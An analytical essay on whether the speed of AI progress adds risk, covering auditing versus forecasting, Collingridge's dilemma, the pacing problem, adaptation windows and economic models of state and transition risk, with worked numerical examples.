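# The pace of AI progress as a source of risk, and how to anticipate capabilities before they arrive

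## The pace of AI progress and the choice between auditing and anticipating

Many rules for artificial intelligence, whether written by government agencies or by the boards of companies that build it, will apply to systems that do not exist yet. One approach, auditing, is to wait for each system, examine it, and use the findings to decide what its developer must do. An audit here means any examination of an existing model or developer through tests, records or interviews. The other approach, anticipation, is to set rules or safeguards based on a forecast of what future systems will be able to do.

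The choice between auditing and anticipating would matter less if AI changed slowly. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the signatories want the means of slowing down to be ready but are not asking for a slowdown now. That same summer, OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials concluded that it showed capabilities similar to those behind earlier restrictions on two Anthropic models (Fortune, 2026). The officials were auditing a model that OpenAI had already built, while the signatories were worried about models that did not yet exist.

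### The basic terms

A developer trains a model by running a program that adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until it handles its training examples well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which makes it a convenient measure for regulators.

Nobody can estimate a model's capabilities precisely. A capability is what an AI system can do when it has good enough prompts and tools and enough computing time. A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed with a better prompt, a search tool, or more time to work through intermediate steps. Elicitation is the effort to bring out such performance, and testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score.

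Deployment means putting a model to use. It often starts with internal deployment, which is use inside the developer's own company before any release. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not it has been released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders who judge the frontier by publicly available models therefore underestimate it.

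Some figures from 2025 can illustrate the difference between a level, a pace and an acceleration. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they were updating their yearly report before the year was out. They cited a study of the longest software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. That length rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours by August.

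The level in August is two hours. The pace is how fast the level changes, which here is roughly a tripling in seven months, or a doubling every four and a half months. Acceleration is an increase in the pace, as would happen if the next tripling took only five months.

Whether AI progress is speeding up depends on the unit of measurement, so people debating it need to agree on one first. Suppose the next tripling also took seven months, so that two hours became six. The doubling time would be unchanged, but the gain in minutes would be three times the previous one (240 rather than 80), which would look like acceleration. The measured level also depends on the success rate required. According to the 2026 review, AI agents "reliably" complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is far below two hours, mostly because reliability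 is a stricter standard than success half the time.

### Two claims that come apart

People who worry about the pace of AI progress usually believe two things. The first is that speed itself adds risk: if two worlds end up with the same AI systems, the one that got there faster was in more danger on the way. The second is that rules should therefore rest partly on forecasts of coming systems, as well as on audits of present ones. The second claim does not follow from the first, and a person could accept either one alone.

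Take the first claim without the second. The ethicist Peter French, in his foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), warned that law and ethics could lag so far behind technology as to become irrelevant. He also thought that predicting the significant outcomes of new technologies was "virtually impossible". Someone of his opinion would look for remedies that need no forecast, such as faster institutions or slower development. The employees' letter leans this way too. In the passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted, the signatories say that society may need "the option to buy time", and one can want time without claiming to know what is coming. (French was writing about effects on whole populations. Those are harder to foresee than a model's score on a test, so his pessimism does not settle whether capability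 forecasts can work.)

The second claim can hold without the first. Suppose that danger depends only on what a model can do, so that one able to help with a biological weapon is exactly as dangerous whether it took two years to arrive or ten. Forecasts would still be necessary wherever the defence takes a long time to build. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records a discussion in which Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum complained that an international standard for managing AI risk had taken four to five years to develop. Work that slow has to begin before the systems it is meant for exist, so it relies on a forecast even if its drafters don't write one down.

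Response time is the time it takes to build a safeguard or rule and put it in place once somebody has seen the need. Response time multiplied by the pace of progress gives how far capability moves in the meantime. If capability doubles every four and a half months, it goes through less than one doubling during a three-month fix, but more than ten while a four-year standard is being prepared, which is an increase of more than a thousandfold. An extrapolation that long isn't reliable, but whatever the exact figure, the people drafting the standard cannot examine anything like the system it will apply to. A fast pace therefore makes forecasts more necessary. It may also make them less accurate, because more changes in the same number of months.

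### Collingridge's dilemma

The choice between acting early, with little knowledge, and acting late, when control is much harder, long predates today's AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily steer a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase that *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes from him.

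The two halves have a common cause, which is why the problem is so hard to solve. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the design of an early technology is still in flux, and its effects become evident only once people build it into products, use it at scale, and make it part of social and economic life. The same process that reveals the effects also makes the technology hard to change.

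Policymakers must act before the evidence on AI's risks is in, a position Bengio and Clare's review calls the "evidence dilemma". The review also describes how AI becomes harder to control once it is in use. A handful of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so repairing one after deployment disrupts everything that depends on it. If a developer has published a model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it.

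Collingridge thought error was unavoidable, so his answer to the dilemma was to make decisions easy to correct rather than to improve forecasting. He wanted several technical options kept open, low fixed costs, and a short time between making a mistake and discovering it. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage very little with the rest of his work, which contains this answer.

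He also distrusted forecasts because of what he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so the forecast comes true. Similarly, AI companies buy data centres because they expect more capable models, and the data centres then help to produce those models. A regulator who relies on such a forecast should know that it is partly a plan, and whose plan it is.

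Collingridge also listed traits that make a technology hard to correct, namely long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in cases including nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. Frontier AI has most of these traits. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The work also needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Lead time is the exception, because a new model can replace its predecessor within months. A bad decision about one model may therefore be easier to undo than one about the industry as a whole.

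*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that Collingridge's problem is really a dilemma and holds that one can do justice to both sides of it. Another critic, whom Genus and Stirling discuss, objects that the split between early and late is too simple. This critic points to a middle period in which a technology is still taking shape and people from several disciplines can work on it together. This seems right for many technologies. Since knowledge grows gradually while control shrinks gradually, there may well be a period with enough of both.

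The dilemma would hold even for a technology that took a century to mature, but the useful middle period gets shorter if capabilities rise faster while people learn about their effects at the old rate. Collingridge's remedy, a policy of small steps, also becomes harder to follow, because people need time to look at the result of one step before taking the next. Genus and Stirling concede that small steps fit badly with problems that call for urgent, large-scale change, such as climate change and social justice.

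### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law and ethical oversight to fall behind the technologies they are supposed to govern. The term is the subtitle of a 2011 volume by Marchant and colleagues, which grew out of a project at Arizona State University. In his chapter, Marchant argues that the gap depends on how fast technology advances and how fast institutions respond. He documents exponential growth in computing power, DNA sequencing and other fields, and presents evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over recent decades. If he is right that institutions have slowed, the gap would widen even if the pace of invention were steady.

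One of his examples shows how a rule becomes outdated. The US Congress tied certain duties under its air-quality law to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. It was foreseeable that the old duties would one day make no sense. A similar problem has already arisen in AI. Some current rules decide which developers have extra duties by the training compute of their models. That was a reasonable measure when regulators chose it, but developers have since learned to gain capability by using more compute when a model answers, after training is over. The 2026 review warns that this may weaken such thresholds.

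In his introduction to the volume, Andrew Askland considers whether the law could wait until a product is nearly ready and examine it then, which is in effect a proposal to rely on audits. He objects that officials who wait must learn everything at the last moment, which delays the product and adds uncertainty. By then the technology may also be "locked in", tied so tightly to other systems that a better design is out of reach. But he acknowledges that early review, under conventions that are about to become obsolete, could stunt something valuable.

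Marchant suggests quicker rule-making, clauses that make a statute expire unless lawmakers renew it, compulsory periodic reviews, specialised courts, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions. Nearly all of these remedies make the law faster or more flexible, and hardly any needs a forecast. People cite the tradition of Collingridge and Marchant to argue that speed is dangerous, but it gives rather little support to the view that rules should rest on predictions.

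Writers on AI have pushed the idea further towards anticipation. Participants in the discussions that ITU recorded found three pacing problems in AI: governance trails the technology, safety research trails capabilities, and standards take years to write. Several of them called for shared early-warning systems and worldwide monitoring for new capabilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to a talking tree in Tolkien that needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

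The pacing problem is good evidence that rules will arrive late, but much weaker evidence about how much harm the delay does. A delay is dangerous only if something goes wrong during it that timely rules would have prevented. In the meantime, AI companies remain subject to tort, contract and criminal law, though Bengio and colleagues call it uncertain how well those bodies of law can deal with harms from AI.

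Anyone who has to act on concerns about the pace of AI progress, or judge those who do, must first decide whether faster progress adds danger even when it leads to the same capabilities. They then need to know what audits can show, because forecasts contain errors and are worth using only where examining present models would come too late or miss something. Anticipating capabilities requires a measure of the pace, forecasts based on it, and some idea of how earlier forecasts turned out. A forecast changes nothing until somebody attaches a trigger to it, meaning a measured or forecast value at which a stated action must begin. The action must also work in the time left. If the forecasts prove poor, Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct becomes more attractive, provided that the pace leaves time to correct them.

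## How speed can add risk when the end point is the same

Two hypothetical worlds start with today's AI systems and end with the same, far more capable ones, but one takes two years and the other takes eight. If the faster world is more dangerous, its speed must be the reason.

It is easy to mistake an earlier danger for a greater one. In November 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the pace of work at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, responded that acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right, but the fast world could simply meet the same total risk sooner. For speed to add risk, something that keeps people safe has to take a certain number of months however fast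 capabilities rise. (The slow world has risks of its own, since it waits six more years for whatever AI might have cured or prevented.)

### What takes the same time in both worlds

Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build. If nobody can start until the dangerous capability appears, people live with the danger for six months in either world, and speed makes no difference. Speed matters when there is some warning. Suppose a weak form of the capability appears in an earlier model, with one sixth of the total development time left before the dangerous form arrives. That gives four months' notice in the fast world, so the safeguard is two months late, and sixteen months' notice in the slow world, so it is ready ten months early.

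Learning from accidents also takes time. Suppose an accident happens halfway through development, and investigators need a year to find the cause and get developers to change their methods. If development takes two years, they finish just as the final systems arrive, and everything built in between may share the flaw. If it takes eight, they finish in year five, with three years of development left. Wider use speeds up some of this learning, because a rare failure appears sooner in a model with a hundred million users than in one with a thousand, but finding the cause and changing an industry's habits are harder to speed up.

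During an eighteen-month research project on the safety of current models, the frontier would cover three quarters of the total distance in the fast world and less than a fifth in the slow one. How much that matters depends on how well the project's results carry over to later models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) give some reasons for concern in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Larger models are harder to interpret, and some aspects of their robustness improve with size while others stay the same or get worse. They also point out that developers can't solve these problems just by adding computing power, as they often can when they want more capability. A good testing method might still work for several generations of models, so speed wouldn't make all safety research obsolete.

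When AI progresses quickly, decisions tend to pass to whoever can make them in time. A company's board can meet tomorrow, but a parliament may need a year to act, which is half the time available if AI reaches the same end point in two years. Competition can also take decisions away from people altogether. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, governments and armed forces may have to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks, or lose to rivals who do.

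Outsiders also have less time to find out what is happening. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and before publication the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even if he was right, people outside the company have to rely on METR's judgement. A shift of power towards fast decision-makers adds risk only if they decide worse than slower bodies would have, or more in their own interest, but slower progress leaves more time to notice and correct such decisions.

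### A worked example of a backlog

When AI progresses quickly, dangers that would otherwise come one after another may come together. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner imagines dealing with several new kinds of misuse at once, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI, all within a few years. She does not "particularly like our chances" in that scenario.

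A simple queue shows why it could matter if dangerous capabilities arrive close together. Suppose defenders need six months to respond to each one, they work on one at a time, and the first arrives at month 0. The table follows six capabilities at two speeds, with all times in months.

| Capability | Arrives (every 4 months) | Answered | Wait | Arrives (every 8 months) | Answered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
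| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 14 | 32 | 38 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 16 | 40 | 46 | 6 |

If a new capability arrives every four months and defenders take six months to answer each one, then after two years they have answered four of the first six, and a seventh is just arriving. If capabilities keep arriving at this rate, the backlog grows by one a year without limit, because three arrive each year and defenders answer two. If capabilities arrive every eight months instead, defenders finish each answer two months before the next capability arrives, so no backlog forms.

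For the same six capabilities, the waits add up to 66 months of exposure at the faster speed and 36 at the slower one. Defenders finish sooner at the faster speed, at month 36 instead of month 46, but the waits are longer and more dangers are unanswered at a time. Spreading the six capabilities over eight years, so that they arrive sixteen months apart, would not reduce exposure further, because the waits would still total 36 months. In this example, speed adds risk only when dangers arrive faster than defenders can answer them.

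Doubling the pace is enough to move from the right half of the table to the left. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because AI was helping with the work. Dangerous capabilities won't necessarily arrive twice as often as a result, but such a change in pace is clearly possible.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that defenders can do only one thing at a time. Two teams could answer each capability in six months even at the faster speed, and the total would fall from 66 months to 36. Working in parallel is realistic for some threats, because vaccine makers and software engineers don't get in each other's way. It is less realistic for a legislature, for the few AI specialists in a government, or for a hospital's computer department, which has to install every fix it receives.

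Faster defence would also clear the backlog. If AI tools cut the response time from six months to four, defenders could keep up, since a backlog grows only when the response time exceeds the spacing. Toner thinks people can use the best models to defend against weaker ones, to some extent and in some cases. Bengio and colleagues object that people must learn how to make AI systems safe before they can have powerful AI defences, and that this may be one of the slow steps.

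In the table, each danger also needs its own defence, which is too pessimistic where one defence works against many threats, as a broad-spectrum antiviral drug would. All dangers also count equally, although sensible defenders would start with the worst.

A forecast helps only up to a point, because it gives defenders a head start but no extra capacity. If they could see each danger coming six months ahead, the total wait would fall to zero at the slower speed. At the faster speed it would fall to 30 months, and the waits would still get longer with each new capability.

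### The adaptation window

The example so far assumes that a capability is dangerous from the day it first appears, which is usually too pessimistic for misuse by criminals or terrorists. A new capability tends to appear first at a few firms, which can restrict access, and only later in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The time in between is the adaptation window. Toner, who calls it an "adaptation buffer", wants societies to use it to prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do.

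She argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. It therefore gets harder for a government to keep terrorists away from a model that can help them make smallpox. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. A permanent ban on access would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

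Instead, she would use the window to make society less vulnerable. Her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, and helping the operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their computer security. She presents these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

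Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may be an underestimate.

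Other estimates vary with the method and the skill:

- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, got 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI systems can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cyber capabilities, where early warning would be especially useful.
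- The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December, and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

Public benchmarks may make the window look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of open models may account for part of the difference. Someone with a gaming computer also has to wait longer than a state or a well-funded gang, because leading open models can need far more hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's recommended setup for one of them, Kimi K3,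 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on the index that Mozilla used.

A four-month window shortens each wait in the table by four months, which cuts total exposure to misuse from 36 months to 12 at the slower speed and from 66 to 42 at the faster one. This helps, but six months of the longest waits at the faster speed arise because the fifth and sixth capabilities are further back in the queue than the fourth, and no fixed window can change that.

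Four to seven months is also very little time for much of what Toner proposes. Stockpiling masks might be feasible, but reworking the security of an entire electricity industry is hardly possible. To lengthen the window, she suggests that developers delay the release of open equivalents for a while, and that forecasters identify a capability before it arrives so that preparation can start earlier. Her strategy deals only with misuse. Danger from an AI system itself may begin inside the first company to build the system, before any window opens.

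### The costs of preparing late and early

Some preparation made before a capability arrives will turn out to be unnecessary or aimed at the wrong threat. Bengio and colleagues accept this because they think the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They add that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

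Suppose that being caught unprepared for a danger would cost 20 times as much as preparing for it, and that preparation works. Preparing early is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the danger will arrive before a late response is ready. Faster AI progress raises that chance, so it justifies preparations that would be wasteful if progress were slower.

Their claim is most convincing for cheap measures that do some good anyway, such as better disease monitoring, and much weaker for drastic ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* cites nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. If preparing costs 10 instead of 1, it is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 50%. Early preparation should therefore begin with measures that cost little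 if the forecast is wrong.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Waiting can be useful even when nobody is building a safeguard, if people learn how dangerous a technology is in the meantime. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled this idea mathematically in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and found that when a technology improves faster, it can be best to adopt it more slowly.

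The economy in their model has many sectors, each of which can use an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster does damage in the sectors that use the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back to the old one. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when it is misused.

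Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance of a disaster and that, if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate of that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A planner who wants the most output over time, with future output discounted, decides when each sector should switch. In simplified notation, and for the case where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

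N − O > p × k × [ O / (r − h) + (d − 1) × N / (r − g) ]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g and h are their yearly growth rates. p is the yearly chance of a disaster, given current beliefs, and k is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The damage is d times N, and r is the discount rate.

The left side is what the sector gains by switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The first term in the brackets is all the future output of the old technology that a stuck sector gives up. The second is all the future damage, minus what the new technology still produces. Acemoglu and Lensman assume at first that damage is at least as large as output, so d is 1 or more.

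Faster growth raises present values because the calculation divides by r − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, a net loss of 1 a year that grows at 2.6% has a present value of about 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500, so the loss from getting stuck with the faster technology is about seven times as large. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future.

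In their example, half of the sectors would get stuck and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. But by the formula, the least dangerous sectors should start earlier with the faster technology, after about 9 years rather than about 18, because it pulls ahead of the old technology sooner. The extra caution under faster growth applies to the more dangerous sectors, which adopt later.

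The result reverses when the damage is small. If a sector's damage is less than its output, the new technology is worth using in the long run even after a disaster, so faster growth calls for faster adoption. Whether faster growth calls for faster or slower adoption therefore depends largely on how bad the harms could be, which nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large justifies a longer delay, even when the expected damage is small.

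Private firms would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a use that is very harmful to society can be profitable for the firm. A separate tax for each sector would correct this in the model, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector to set it. A cruder alternative is to let the less harmful sectors choose freely and make the others wait until the risk is low enough.

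The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so they can learn by waiting. If the harms appear only in use, waiting teaches much less, and a few early trials would be better. The economists acknowledge this, and also that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse. The contrast between 40 and 60 years also depends on the growth rate of 3.8% being so close to the discount rate of 4%.

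The model also takes the speed of technical progress as given, so it supports caution in adopting a fast-improving technology but doesn't address whether to slow its development. And it assumes that the planner controls adoption, but a government loses that control once the weights of a dangerous AI model are public.

### The objection that adoption is slow anyway

The world may already be delaying its use of new AI without anyone planning it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that harm follows adoption, and that adoption is slow because people and organisations take time to change. If so, the fast and slow worlds may differ much less than they seem to, because a model can't do much damage until someone puts it in charge of something important, whether it took two years to build or eight.

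The evidence on adoption from 2026 is mixed. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI models and 57% used open ones. That is quick for a technology that most people first encountered when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But a firm can count as an adopter without handing over any important decisions to AI, so the figures are weak evidence about the kind of adoption that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor.

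Another finding in the same report supports them. Companies still prefer closed models even though open ones perform nearly as well and often cost far less. Mozilla attributes this to the effort it takes to deploy, manage and govern a model. Capability and a low price were evidently not enough for quick adoption.

Slow adoption in hospitals or banks does not protect against failures inside the AI companies themselves. Anthropic was already using its models to develop their successors when METR studied it, and a failure there could do harm before any other firm had adopted the model.

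Some dangers depend little on adoption. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. A hostile government with such a model could exploit a weakness like this even if no business ever used the model. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Better encryption will not protect data they have already copied.

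This shows how a danger can arise without wide adoption, but it is not an example of large-scale harm. The two companies said their findings posed no immediate threat to the public. US agencies likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The companies also told the government before the public, which is roughly how Toner would want them to use an adaptation window.

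Slow adoption can also increase risk, because it delays defences. The NSA asked the owners of national security systems to list everything that depends on vulnerable encryption and, where necessary, to plan for new hardware. MeriTalk notes that some components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The slowness that keeps a new AI model out of a power company's control room also keeps its old encryption in place, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the company to change either one.

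## Whether slower progress would lower the total risk

Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but during that time they still face risks from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and today's AI models. Whether slowing down lowers the total risk depends on how dangerous the wait is and how much safer it makes the next stage.

### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer that condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The arrival of superintelligent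 AI is perhaps the clearest example. AI can also create state risks, since a downloadable model that helps people make viruses is a danger for as long as it is in circulation.

To add up a state risk, one starts from the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per year if none has happened yet. The chance of at least one catastrophe over a period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the hazard rate summed over the period. If the background hazard is a constant 0.2% a year, H is 0.02 after ten years and P is about 2%. A ten-year delay therefore costs about 2 percentage points, and it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the transition risk by more than that. Suppose that launching a superintelligent system today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Ten years of safety work that lowered this to 19% would not be worth the wait, but ten years that lowered it to 10% clearly would.

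The calculation assumes that a successful transition ends the background hazard, for example because AI helps to prevent wars and pandemics. If nuclear war is just as likely after the transition, the delay does not add to that risk, because people face the same danger during those ten years either way.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worked out how long to wait before launching AGI. Waiting lowers the total risk as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly background hazard of catastrophe. If the transition risk falls at a steady rate r and the background hazard is h, the best time to launch is when the transition risk reaches h / (h + r). For a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105, so with a background hazard of 0.2% the launch should wait until the risk is about 1.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes more than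 22 years. Waiting forever is never optimal in the model, because a constant background hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain.

### Why faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who worry about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their simplest model has only state risk, and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The world has to pass through every level, so the risk it takes at each one is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there:

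H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

Here h(A) is the hazard at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes that level. If a dangerous stretch has a hazard of 0.2% a year, crossing it in 50 years adds 10% to H, and crossing it in 25 years adds 5%. Stopping partway is the worst choice, because the hazard then continues indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 state. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

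This helps only if technology eventually becomes safe, and many people expect the opposite. The economists answer that richer societies will pay more for safety. In their second model, the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up to reduce risk. Better technology raises the hazard, but it also makes people richer. Extra consumption is then worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they give up a larger share.

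If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard first rises and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in which pollution rises and later falls as a country grows richer. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and keeps rising for about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. A delay that cut the transition risk from 20% to 18% could easily be worth more.

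The model's planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future but must balance consumption against safety correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the result can fail if policy is poor, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They also construct a case in which faster technology is disastrous. Safety measures in this case improve with time regardless of technology, reducing the hazard by a factor proportional to 1/(1+t)² after t years. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the accumulated hazard stays finite. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the accumulated hazard is ten times as large as in the slower case after a century and keeps growing without limit, so catastrophe is certain. If a safeguard takes a fixed number of months to build however fast AI improves, the world is closer to this case than to the optimistic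 one.

Wealth may also fail to make people cautious. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected in 2019 that fear of being conquered can drive a country to develop dangerous technology however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that in an economy run by AI, the AI may never take the necessary precautions if developers fix its values before anyone realises that growth is adding to the risk.

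The result for state risk also applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. It doesn't cover cases where AI advances twice as fast but vaccine factories and legislatures don't speed up. The economists say that speeding up vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace of research.

One could test Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism by measuring whether societies give up a growing share of their income for safety as technology advances. They believe this share has risen over the centuries. For AI, the relevant figure would be spending on safety compared with spending on capability.

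### When the hazard depends on the pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the pace of progress raised to some power z. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^z but halves the number of years the transition takes, so total transition risk changes by a factor of 2^(z−1). If z is 1, as when each new invention carries a fixed risk, the pace makes no difference to the total. If z is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total risk.

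The table combines this with a background hazard of 0.2% a year. It assumes that a dangerous stretch of AI development would last ten years at the current pace and add a hazard of 0.5% a year during that time. The figures are accumulated hazards in percent, which are slightly higher than the corresponding probabilities.

| Pace | Years | Background risk | Transition risk (z = 1) | Total (z = 1) | Transition risk (z = 2) | Total (z = 2) |
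|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 40 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| Half | 20 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Current | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Double | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

When z is 1, faster is always safer. When z is 2, the safest pace is the one at which development adds as much hazard per year as the background does. Slowing to that pace would stretch the ten years to about sixteen and lower the total from 7 to 6.3. That gain is small in this example, while doubling the original pace would add 4 points to the total of 7.

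In the previous section's queue of dangerous capabilities, doubling the pace raised total exposure from 36 months to 66, which corresponds to an exponent z of about 1.9. At slower speeds, where no backlog formed, z was 1. The exponent may therefore vary with speed, so a finding that acceleration did no harm in the past would not prove that it is harmless now.

Good policy can offset a high exponent, z, because faster progress gives people a reason to take more precautions. With the parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, z would have to exceed 5 before a brief acceleration raised the risk. That threshold applies only once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, which in the simulation is still about 25 years away. Until then, the threshold is 1. The higher threshold also depends on precautions that work for many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new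 diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this part of their work as "in no sense a thorough study".

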